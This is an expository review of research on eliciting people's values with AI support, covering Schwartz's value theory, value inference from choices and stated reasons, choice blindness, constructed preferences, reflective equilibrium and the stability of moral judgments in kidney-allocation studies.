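# Eliciting Human Values through Deliberation with AI Support

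## What it means to elicit values with people and AI together

Value elicitation means finding out what people consider important in a decision and how much weight each person gives it. In hybrid approaches, people and AI systems share this work. Software drafts an account of a person's values from their choices and writing, and the person corrects the draft, thinks it over or argues about it with others. These methods are useful to governments that consult citizens and to AI researchers, who need to know what people value before they can build systems that respect it.

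In the spring of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch government had to decide which lockdown measures to relax between 20 May and 20 July without overloading the hospitals. 30,000 citizens advised it through a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online consultation in which people divide a budget, points or another scarce resource among policy options and explain their choices (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021, *Public participation in crisis policymaking*). Here the scarce resource was hospital capacity, and one of the eight options would let visitors back into nursing homes. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues later studied the written explanations in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (2022) and quote a participant who favored this option: "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona."

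Wanting the nursing homes open is a stance, a position for or against a particular policy. The stance is based on values, the things a person treats as important and as reasons for choosing, such as freedom, safety or (in this comment) mental health. Almost everyone cares about both freedom and safety, so we learn very little about a person's stance from knowing that they hold these two values. People differ more in their value preferences, the relative importance they give to different values.

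A value ranking expresses those preferences as an order. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, define it as a relation over a fixed set of values with two main properties. It covers every pair, so for any two values the person either ranks one higher or ranks them equally. It is also transitive, so someone who puts safety above freedom and freedom above prosperity must put safety above prosperity. This definition doesn't allow the answer that two values cannot be compared, which some people would surely want to give. The authors accept this as a starting simplification, partly because incomplete orders are hard to combine fairly.

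The Dutch participants studied the options individually and could not ask questions or discuss them. They could still engage in self-reflection, which means examining one's own values and reasons, alone or with a questioner's prompts. Deliberation, however, means exchanging and weighing reasons with other people before deciding. Mouter and colleagues acknowledge that critics of individual consultations argue people have no ready-made preferences about something as unfamiliar as a lockdown and form them by talking to each other.

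In hybrid intelligence, people and AI systems each do part of a task and correct each other. Research on values takes the term from Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), who define it in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments human intellect instead of replacing it, and that reaches goals neither could reach alone. They call for systems that are collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) had already defined the term similarly in *Hybrid Intelligence*, adding the condition that people and machines keep improving by learning from each other. A program that sorts survey comments by topic saves labor, but under either definition it counts as hybrid intelligence only if a comparison shows that people and the program do better together than either would alone.

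### Broad values and context-specific values

Much of this research builds on or challenges a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives values from three requirements of human survival: bodily needs, coordination between individuals, and the welfare of groups. Since every society faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people everywhere to recognize the resulting values.

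In the original theory, Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle. Neighboring values are compatible, so a person can pursue both in one action, while values on opposite sides conflict. There are two main conflicts. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism ("openness to change") oppose conformity, tradition and security ("conservation"), and power and achievement ("self-enhancement") oppose universalism and benevolence ("self-transcendence"). The quarrel over lockdowns belongs to the first, because freedom falls under self-direction and safety under security. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful, and a later version has 19.

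Schwartz also wrote questionnaires based on his theory. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents pick the most and least important, then rate the rest from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in sentences such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and respondents rate how much each person resembles them. The survey assumes that people have consciously articulated their values and can report them accurately, while the portraits assume only that people recognize their values when they compare themselves with somebody else.

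The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version of the portraits, which takes most respondents two to five minutes. This version is fairly rough, because items meant to measure the same value agree only moderately. Their average reliability is .57, where 1 is perfect, compared with .77 for the newest version, which has 57 items.

None of these questionnaires mentions a situation. Schwartz left situations out deliberately because he wants to measure broad values, the guiding principles a person holds across situations. He allows that a person's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones, and that researchers can reword the instructions to ask about a setting such as work or family.

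Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues go further and argue that a concrete decision needs its own list of values. They define a context-specific value as one that applies within a context and takes its meaning from it. Privacy on social media, for instance, means control over what others collect and pass on, while elsewhere it may mean being left alone. The values their annotators found in the Dutch lockdown comments included mental health, economic security and belonging to a group. For energy policy, Liscio and colleagues suggest that residents will find it easier to choose between preserving the landscape and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and that officials will learn more from the answer. AI ethics has the same problem with general values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) reports that hundreds of guidelines state values so vaguely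 that developers have to interpret them for the problem at hand. However, context-specific lists are hard to reuse, since we can infer little about a person's view of wind turbines from how they rank lockdown values.

### Why asking and watching both fall short

Questionnaires have the advantage of being direct, but Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that direct questions about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do in real life. They also think that many people can express their values only when faced with a concrete situation. Some evidence supports their criticism. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues cite work by Boyd and coauthors in which values drawn from people's writing, such as Facebook status messages, predicted behavior better than values from questionnaires like Schwartz's.

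Watching what people do has the opposite problem, because one action can serve several values. A household that installs solar panels may care about sustainability, its electricity bill, both, or neither. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, observes that most widely used AI systems are nonetheless built on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values.

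More data of the same sort may not help, because behavior alone does not reveal both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. Mindermann and Armstrong described this problem in 2018 for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer people's goals from their actions. A man who stays indoors throughout a lockdown may value safety most, or he may value freedom most but fear the fine, or he may have badly misjudged the danger of going out. An observer needs a further assumption or other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

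Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues propose using the reasons people give as further evidence of their values. Their method would consider actions and justifications together, and would ask concrete questions ("why did you choose this option?") instead of general ones about the importance of freedom. Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral choices come from intuition and not from reasoning, in which case people may compose some of their reasons afterward. In their 2024 paper, Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this view but set it aside. They write that they want to treat valuing as a deliberative process that can support public participation, not to explain how individuals make moral choices. That aim is defensible for a consultation, but it leaves open how far the reasons explain the choices.

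### The three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* divides value inference into identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification means determining which values are relevant to the decision. People supply opinions, and a group of them reads those opinions and names the values. Software can choose which opinions to show the group, so that nobody has to read tens of thousands. In existing methods, a few experts name the values. Liscio and colleagues want a representative set of the people affected to take an active part and to update the list of values over time.

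Estimation means working out how each person ranks the values on the list. People make choices and explain them. Language software detects the values in the explanations, combines them with the choices and computes a ranking, which the person can then check. The researchers expect to repeat this step because preferences change and people are often unaware of their own. *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023), a short version of the same proposal, argues for involving people on the grounds that what is implicit in their thinking does not easily show up in behavioral data, however good the algorithm.

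Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one ranking for society, or into several if people fall into distinct groups. Software does the arithmetic, but the people affected need a say in the principle behind it, such as whether the result should be close to the majority's rankings or avoid being too far from anyone's.

An invented citizen called Amber illustrates how the steps connect. Policy makers are drafting COVID-19 rules and set up an online discussion, where participants argue about the proposals and vote on them while artificial agents moderate. From Amber's behavior on the platform the software estimates her ranking, and the estimate turns out noticeably different from society's. Her own software agent looks into the gap, for which the authors give three possible reasons:

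- The list of values leaves out something that Amber cares about, so identification needs another look.
- The software has misread her behavior, which is a fault in estimation.
- Amber disputes that her ranking differs from society's at all, and the aggregation has to be re-examined.

The agent might ask Amber why she upvoted a certain comment, or show her which values it found in her arguments. Amber and her agent can then discuss this with other participants. Together they might add a value to the list, adapt the language software to a minority language, or change the aggregation rule. The authors insist that none of these adjustments should be fully automatic. Amber's ranking may still differ from everyone else's, which they consider acceptable because she has at least reflected on it.

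The proposal appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas and includes no trial with real participants. In its example, the agent starts its inquiry because Amber differs from the rest. If the software had mistakenly judged her values to be close to the average, nothing would have prompted a check, and the process would have continued with the wrong values recorded for her. A system that mainly questions dissenters might also nudge them toward the majority, even if each question is fair.

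### Four kinds of inconsistency

Amber's case involves a difference between people. Three other mismatches occur within one person, and they call for different remedies.

A person may answer the same question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked participants ten times over two weeks which patient should receive the only available kidney. If a person's answers change between sessions, they may have changed their mind, been in a different mood, or reacted to something the researchers did not track. A survey that asks each question only once cannot detect these changes.

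A choice-reason conflict is a mismatch between the values a person's choices imply and the values they name when explaining those choices. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, whose data come from a Dutch survey on energy policy, give the example of someone who supports a solar subsidy that others favor for its sustainability, but who mentions only economic efficiency when asked why.

Broad values can also clash with a particular judgment, as when someone who generally ranks freedom above safety supports a curfew. If the ranking is meant as a rule for every case, the person has broken it. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues use nearly the same example, of a person who prefers freedom in general but safety in a pandemic, and treat it as normal because priorities depend on context. A questioner would have to find out whether the person sees the pandemic as an exception or had not noticed the tension.

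Finally, people can differ without anyone being mistaken. Two citizens may both be consistent and still rank freedom and safety in opposite orders. More self-reflection may not bring them closer, and if discussion does not either, some rule has to combine their rankings or choose between them.

A language model may attach the wrong value to a sentence in a person's explanation, making their choice and reasons appear to conflict when they don't. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues propose first asking whether the software labeled the explanation correctly. If the label is wrong, the participant corrects it. Otherwise, the participant gets help to reflect and may change the choice or add further reasons. Without this check, a participant might revise a sound answer to remove a conflict that was only a labeling error.

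Even a correct reading does not always mean that the person is confused. Some people fail to act on values they sincerely hold, which researchers call the value-action gap. Others differ from the analyst in their assumptions about which values an option serves. The supporter of the solar subsidy may believe that it saves money, in which case their choice is consistent with their reason, and the apparent mismatch comes from the analyst's table of which policy promotes which value.

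### Changes of stance and changes of values

A person's stance on a policy depends on their values and on what they believe the policy will do. Participants in the Dutch lockdown consultation saw estimates of each option's effects. Overall, they advised relaxing the rules, but not so far as to heavily overload the health care system. Someone who ranks safety above freedom might therefore oppose reopening when hospital wards are full and support it a month later when beds are free, without changing that ranking.

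The point also holds for finer trade-offs. Mouter and colleagues estimated that participants gave preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 the same weight as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. A citizen who kept these weights would still recommend different measures if the epidemiologists revised their forecasts.

People's values can also change while their opinion on a policy stays the same. The participant who wanted visitors in nursing homes because of loneliness might still want them after a discussion, but now mainly because residents should decide such things for themselves. Votes taken before and after would miss that change, yet they would show a large change in the citizen who had only learned that the hospitals had room and whose values hadn't changed. To find out whether deliberation changes values, researchers have to measure how participants rank the same list of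 values before and after it.

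## Theories of what deliberation does to values

Suppose researchers record how a resident ranks freedom and safety, have her discuss lockdown rules with her neighbors, and find that her ranking has changed. She may have discovered what she already valued. She may have had no ranking for this decision until somebody asked, and then formed one. Or she may have corrected a flaw in her earlier view. Each explanation has defenders in philosophy or psychology, who disagree about which way rankings will move and how long a new one will last.

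### What choices alone cannot settle

The resident's votes before and after the discussion cannot show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem, which also came up with the man who stayed indoors throughout a lockdown. They divide a person into two parts: a reward function, which assigns every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Any behavior fits any reward function, provided the observer is free to choose the planner. Here are two accounts of that man:

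- He wants to stay home, and he does what he wants most.
- He wants to go out, and he does what he wants least.

The second account sounds absurd, but it matches his behavior just as well, and watching him for longer will not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual way scientists discard absurd ones, does not rule it out either. A program that describes someone with reversed wants and reversed planning needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is barely longer than the original. A program that describes someone who wants nothing and just acts as he does is shorter than any sensible account.

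If a resident votes differently after a discussion, an observer can say either that her values changed or that she now makes fewer mistakes in pursuing the same values. To decide between these explanations, researchers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what counts as wanting something and what counts as an error. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree on who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

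Liscio and colleagues use written reasons as further evidence. Written reasons are also behavior, so this evidence helps only if we assume something about how reasons relate to values. They take that assumption from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler.

### Reasons as evidence of values already held

*Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) sets out the four conditions in Scheffler's account of valuing. To value opera for its own sake, a person must believe that it is worthwhile, tend to have emotions about it (such as disappointment at a canceled performance), feel that those emotions are appropriate, and tend to treat facts about opera as reasons when deciding what to do. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler applies the last condition to relationships, saying that to value one is partly to treat the other person's needs and desires as reasons for action.

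Liscio and colleagues infer that if someone chose by weighing their values, those values will appear in their explanation. They built on this idea an algorithm that prioritizes a participant's reasons over their choices when the two conflict. The inference is weaker than it looks. Scheffler claims that someone who values privacy will tend to count it as a reason, but it doesn't follow that someone who gives privacy as a reason values it. They may have picked it up from the consultation's website, or may think it sounds respectable. The inference also applies only to people who chose by weighing their values, which excludes a participant who chose in a hurry and then filled in the explanation box.

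Kubala has a different objection, which favors asking for reasons. He argues that people can value things they do not believe to be valuable. His character Rafael considers professional sport a waste of time, but gets caught up in a football tournament while living in Munich. He follows the players, watches the matches in pubs and is frustrated when Spain scores, and he sees nothing inappropriate in his frustration. He still says no when asked whether following football is worthwhile. Rafael would not mention football on a questionnaire about what matters to him, but he would mention it when giving his reasons for spending an evening in the pub.

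If deliberation merely reveals values, a person's reported ranking should change only if their first answer was incomplete or careless. There is no reason to expect everyone's ranking to move in the same direction. The new ranking should last, because the person's values have not changed, and a second discussion should alter it less than the first.

### People who defend answers they did not give

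In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's answer for another and ask them to explain it, to test how closely people's reasons follow their earlier answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated abstract principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a page on which some statements said the opposite. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of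 which had been reversed.

Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even when suspicions mentioned only afterward are counted, and 69% accepted at least one. They also missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged which position each explanation supported. Fifty-three percent of participants gave at least one explanation that all three raters judged to support the opposite of the participant's original view.

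When an answer had not been altered, the position raters inferred from the explanation correlated .59 with the participant's rating. When participants accepted a reversed answer, the inferred position correlated .71 with the false rating. Explanations fitted planted answers at least as well as real ones, so agreement between a choice and its stated reason is not good evidence that the person held the value beforehand. Software that checks only for conflicts between choices and reasons would have found few problems in these explanations.

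Later work raises doubts about whether the participants were really blind. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues had people choose between photographs on a computer and sometimes showed them the rejected picture as their choice. They also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, the 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterward they identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and their pupils had widened on those trials too. Most of those who never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, which used black-and-white faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, though this may be partly because faces are harder to remember.

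Of the ten people in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment who never objected, eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. This finding may not apply to Hall and colleagues' participants, who were taking moral positions rather than choosing photographs and had several chances afterward to say that they had noticed something. But even if many of them did notice, and so knew their own views, the reasons they gave would still be a poor guide to their values, because they would have been knowingly defending answers that were not theirs.

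It is less clear that defending a false answer changes people's minds. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' survey replies during a Swedish election campaign so that the replies put them in the opposite political camp. Voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about altered replies, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Consultations do not swap people's answers, and many participants may explain their real choices accurately. The experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for a view they did not already hold, but not how often this happens.

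### Reasons that are not causes

Hall and colleagues think their results partly support Haidt's view in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people compose moral reasons after an intuitive judgment. They also see a problem for this view, because if people had strong gut feelings about surveillance or immigration, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) objects that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgment.

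Haidt's doubt is mainly about private reasoning. His model gives social influence a large role, so it allows for discussion to change people's judgments. But it implies that someone who reflects alone will usually keep the same judgment and find better arguments for it.

Liscio and colleagues set Haidt's doubt aside partly by appealing to legitimacy. One way to fill in the argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine and dispute. People can do this whether or not the reasons caused anyone's choice, much as an appeal court can assess a written ruling without knowing what first inclined the judge. This is a good defense of collecting and publishing reasons, but it does little to support using them to estimate someone's value ranking. A ranking is supposed to predict what that person will weigh heavily next time, and we can't expect a reason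 that played no part in this choice to predict the next one.

### Preferences made on the spot

The second explanation is that people often have no existing value for deliberation to reveal, so they form one as they deliberate. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic illustrates this with a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks that much of the evidence on preferences supports this umpire's view.

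Some of this evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when asked for a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the other. For years, economists tried and failed to eliminate these preference reversals with larger incentives and clearer instructions. The reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

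Slovic attributes many preference reversals to the form of the answer. Because a price is an amount of money, setting one draws attention to the amounts at stake, while choosing between bets draws attention to the odds. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as movie passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The same citizens' rankings of policies could therefore differ depending on whether a consultation has them divide points among the policies or set a budget.

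In their collection *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as building preferences from whatever cues are available, but they do not conclude that people value nothing. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff suggested in *Value Elicitation* (1991) that people have a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each unfamiliar question.

Preferences that people construct while making a choice can fade quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as salary and length of commute, then to choose between two imaginary offers and rate the features again. At the moment of choice, the students' ratings had shifted toward the offer they were choosing, with their average lean toward it rising from 0.41 to 0.95 on a scale from −5 to 5. A week later it was 0.10,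 which was not statistically different from where it began. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes.

The students also rated how much each feature mattered, from 0 to 8, which is closer to a value ranking. Ratings for features that counted against their chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 and had risen only to 4.75 a week later. The paper emphasizes how quickly the shifts disappeared, but most of this one remained. The experiment was small and hypothetical, so it doesn't show how long people keep a new view of freedom or safety. Still, if deliberation mainly constructs preferences, the direction of change should depend on how the organizers frame the question, and much of the change may be gone by the time they publish their results.

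### The Deliberative Value Formation model

In *The Deliberative Value Formation model*, Kenter, Reed and Fazey (2016) propose that people have broad values that are fairly stable but often dormant, and that they construct context-specific values by applying these to the decision at hand. They developed the model for decisions about nature, where people are asked to value unfamiliar things such as biodiversity.

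People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. Someone who cares deeply about wildlife may refuse to donate toward saving a species because they think it is not in danger or that someone else is responsible for saving it. New information can therefore change what a person considers important in a decision without changing their broad values.

The model comes with a six-step template for running a discussion. Imagine a coastal town that is considering whether to let the sea flood some farmland to create a salt marsh:

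1. The organizers explain what the decision is, how they will use the results, who is taking part and what lies outside the group's power.
2. Participants discuss their broad values, perhaps by telling stories. A farmer and a birdwatcher might find that they both care about what they leave to their grandchildren.
3. They examine their beliefs about the marsh: whether it would reduce flooding, who would lose income, and who is responsible for compensating them.
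4. They compare each option with the broad values from step 2.
5. They discuss what ought to happen, and from this work out how much farmland, birds and flood protection matter in this decision.
6. They express the result as a ranking, a rating, a vote or an amount of money.

Kenter and colleagues expect a short workshop to change context-specific values more readily than broad ones. Broad values may also shift a little if the group discusses them explicitly, but the change is likely to last only if the social cues that prompted it persist or recur. Participants will often move toward the common good as they hear how a decision affects others, but they will not necessarily value nature more. In one of Kenter's studies, people offered less money for nature after discussing it and comparing it with other priorities.

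The model also allows for worse outcomes. Participants may adopt the views of dominant members or say what they think the facilitator wants to hear, and those who feel threatened may hold their existing views more firmly. Kenter and colleagues list nine factors that shape the result, including the mix of people, the time available and the skill of the facilitator. These factors are useful for planning a workshop, but they make the model hard to refute, because it can account for learning, conformity and entrenchment alike. The claim that context-specific values change first is easier to test, and researchers have measured values before and after workshops on marine conservation. They need to interpret a closer fit between broad and context-specific values with care, because participants are told to look for one in step 4.

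### Correcting values through reflection

Correcting a value, unlike discovering or constructing one, implies that the person's earlier view was mistaken. The best-known account of how people correct their moral views is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with considered judgments, meaning those they made calmly, with confidence and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment clash, the person can revise either one, and they go back and forth until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called this result reflective equilibrium.

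Suppose a woman believes that people may decide which risks to take. She also thinks that a nursing home was right to turn away a visitor with a cough, though he was happy to take the risk and her principle seems to require letting him in. She is surer of the judgment, and realizes that the danger would have fallen on the residents, so she adds an exception to the principle for risks to others who have not agreed to them. Then she remembers approving when the same home refused to let a dying man see his wife, even though hardly anyone else would have been in danger, because he had a private room and the staff had protective clothing. This time she keeps the principle and gives up the judgment.

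She may well rank freedom above safety before and after this. A researcher who compared only her rankings would record no change, even though she had narrowed one principle and reversed her opinion of one case. To detect correction, researchers would have to ask people about cases as well as values.

On Rawls's account, people should end up with fewer contradictions, and their new views should hold until a case unsettles them. Two people who start from different judgments may still disagree widely. Greater consistency alone does not show that people have corrected their views. Simon and colleagues' students also became more consistent, because they adjusted their ratings to suit the job they were about to choose. A better test is whether someone's revised principle still guides them weeks later, in a case they had not considered.

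Consistency doesn't guarantee good values either. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a person can make a set of prejudices consistent. Rawls's restriction to considered judgments excludes some of these, such as views formed in anger or out of self-interest, but it would not exclude a prejudice held calmly.

### Thinking alone or arguing with others

A person can carry out Rawls's method alone. Two theories conflict on whether people do it well that way, and the answer matters for software that questions one participant at a time.

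The political theorist Robert Goodin defends solitary reflection in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), partly because millions of citizens can't all talk to each other. Even in a small group, much of the deliberation happens in the mind of each listener, who has to imagine how things look to the speaker. Goodin argues that people can do the same for those who are absent, including foreigners and future generations, especially with the help of books and films. He means this to supplement public discussion. If he is right, people who receive good information about others' lives should give more weight to those others' interests before any discussion starts. Goodin and Simon Niemeyer later looked for this pattern in a citizens' jury.

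In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments. When people produce arguments, they look mostly for points on their own side and are easily satisfied with what they find. They are more demanding when they judge other people's arguments. Someone reasoning alone has nobody to challenge them, so they collect support for what they already think and become more confident in it.

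Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment in which participants heard a recording of a likable or an unpleasant person. Those who then spent time thinking about the person ended up with more extreme opinions than those the researchers had distracted. On a well-known logic puzzle, however, about 80% of groups find the answer, compared with about 10% of people working alone. The puzzle has a correct answer that one member can demonstrate to the rest, but there may be no such answer to how a town should weigh farmland against birds. Mercier and Sperber also expect discussion to help only when members disagree. They expect a group that agrees from the start to become more extreme, as a lone thinker does.

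Goodin's theory supports using software that shows participants how a decision looks to the people it affects. Under Mercier and Sperber's theory, a chatbot that only asks for more reasons would make participants more committed to their existing rankings. To avoid this, it would have to raise objections.

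## Repeated surveys: how often people contradict themselves

The resident who changed her ranking of freedom and safety after talking to her neighbors might have given a different answer even without that conversation. To learn how often that happens, researchers have to ask people the same question repeatedly without intervening between surveys.

### The same two patients, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two kidney studies, with 30 and 82 participants recruited online. In each of up to ten sessions, participants chose one imaginary patient from each of 60 pairs. Many people dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions.

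The researchers repeated six of the pairs in every session, and twice per session in the second study. They disguised the repeats by swapping the patients' positions on the screen and reordering their characteristics. They designed three of the pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years, but was obese. Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time.

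Response stability is the percentage of times a person gives their more common answer when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, for a person who picks each patient equally often.

On the easy pairs, average stability was about 99% in both studies. On the controversial pairs in the second study, it was 86–88%. In the first study, only one pair really divided the participants, and stability on that pair was 90%. People therefore departed from their usual answer 10–14% of the time when the choice was controversial. (The paper's abstract gives 10–18%, but its tables contain no figure as high as 18%.) Five of the 52 participants in the second study never changed their answer on any repeated pair, while a few split their choices almost evenly on the controversial ones.

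Haste does not seem to explain the wavering. In the pair described above, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. Accidental choices were probably rare too, because the second study asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between patients alone does not explain the wavering either. The patients in one easy pair differed on five characteristics, as many as in the controversial pairs, and stability was still 99%.

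A better explanation is that some choices were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic and added the weights into a priority score for each patient. On controversial pairs, participants were less stable when the two scores were closer (a correlation of .43 between stability and the gap in scores). This test looks slightly circular, because the repeated pairs seem to have been among the choices used to estimate the weights. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) estimated the weights only from pairs that weren't repeated and found the same link among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Their participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when seven of the eight characteristics favored the same patient.

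The earlier researchers also asked whether the weights changed. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session and used each model to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, only slightly more than models of two different people (73%). For a simulated participant who always followed the same rules, the figure was 89%. The researchers take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but the simulated participant never answered at random and followed a very simple procedure, checking one characteristic at a time. Models of someone with constant weights who sometimes answered at random would also differ between sessions.

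### What a before-and-after study would record

Suppose someone's stability is 86%, meaning that they pick Patient A 86% of the time, independently in each session. They will give different answers in two sessions about 24% of the time, rather than 14%, because either answer can be the unusual one. The chance that they pick A and then B is 0.86 × 0.14, or about 12%, and the chance that they pick B and then A is the same.

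Suppose 100 such people attend a workshop between the sessions, and it has no effect. On average, 86 choose A beforehand and 14 choose B. Afterward, 12 of the 86 switch to B, and 12 of the 14 switch to A. The organizers could report that 24 people changed their answers, and even that the workshop persuaded nearly everyone who had favored B. A comparison group of the same size that answered twice without attending would also show about 24 changes, so the organizers would see that they had been wrong to credit the workshop.

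The totals in this example are still 86 and 14 after the workshop. Random wavering does not change them, so a shift in the totals is better evidence of an effect than the number of people who switched. Researchers still need a comparison group, because a shift could also come from alarming news that everyone read that week.

The 24% figure drops somewhat because some people are more consistent than others. Suppose half the group always picks the same patient and the other half picks their usual patient 72% of the time. Average stability is still 86%, but only the second half changes answers, about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), which makes 20% overall. This roughly matches the kidney data, where stability on the controversial pairs varied between people by a similar amount. If a workshop asks its questions twice in one afternoon, people may remember their first answers, which would lower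 the figure further. However, a ranking of five values contains ten pairs, so each person has ten chances to reverse one.

### Dilemmas and questionnaires

Kidney choices could be unusually unstable, so it helps to compare them with other moral judgments. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should sacrifice the one, then did so again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Those that crossed changed by a large amount, 3.6 points on average.

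The 14% counts changes between two sessions, so it is comparable to the 20% calculated above for controversial kidney pairs, not to the kidney result it resembles. The dilemmas also allowed a neutral answer, and about another 11% of ratings moved to or from it. Overall, the two kinds of judgment seem about equally unstable.

Psychologists usually report the stability of questionnaires as a test-retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else. It averaged .66 for the dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its developers found correlations of .68 to .82, but another team found .46 to .75. A 17-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory is about as stable, with correlations of .65 to .69 over a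 year.

Questionnaire scores have an advantage in this comparison because they combine several answers, which cancels out some of the random error. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with individual items from two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. Asking about general principles instead of hard cases therefore does not seem to make people's answers more stable.

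A high test-retest correlation also does not show that a group's values stayed the same. If a workshop led every participant to rate fairness one point higher, the correlation would still be 1. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used German surveys that followed the same people for years and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. Such slow development can hardly explain why someone chooses one patient on Tuesday and a different one on Thursday.

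### Why people waver

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. They included two pairs of patients on which participants in the earlier research had often changed their answers. While explaining their opinions, four interviewees changed their minds about whether a characteristic mattered. One had said that a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life.

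Six interviewees were unsure of their decisions, and some wanted facts that the descriptions left out. For example, two said that a patient's children matter mainly if they are young, but the descriptions gave only the number of dependents. Someone who pictures toddlers in one session and teenagers in the next could choose differently without any change in values. Others found the patients evenly matched and looked for a tie-breaker. One decided by years of life gained "in a spot of indecisiveness", while another thought the pros and cons canceled out and chose whoever had waited longest. If people use whichever tie-breaker comes to mind, their answers will vary. The interviews make both explanations plausible but cannot show why answers change between sessions, because each person took part only once.

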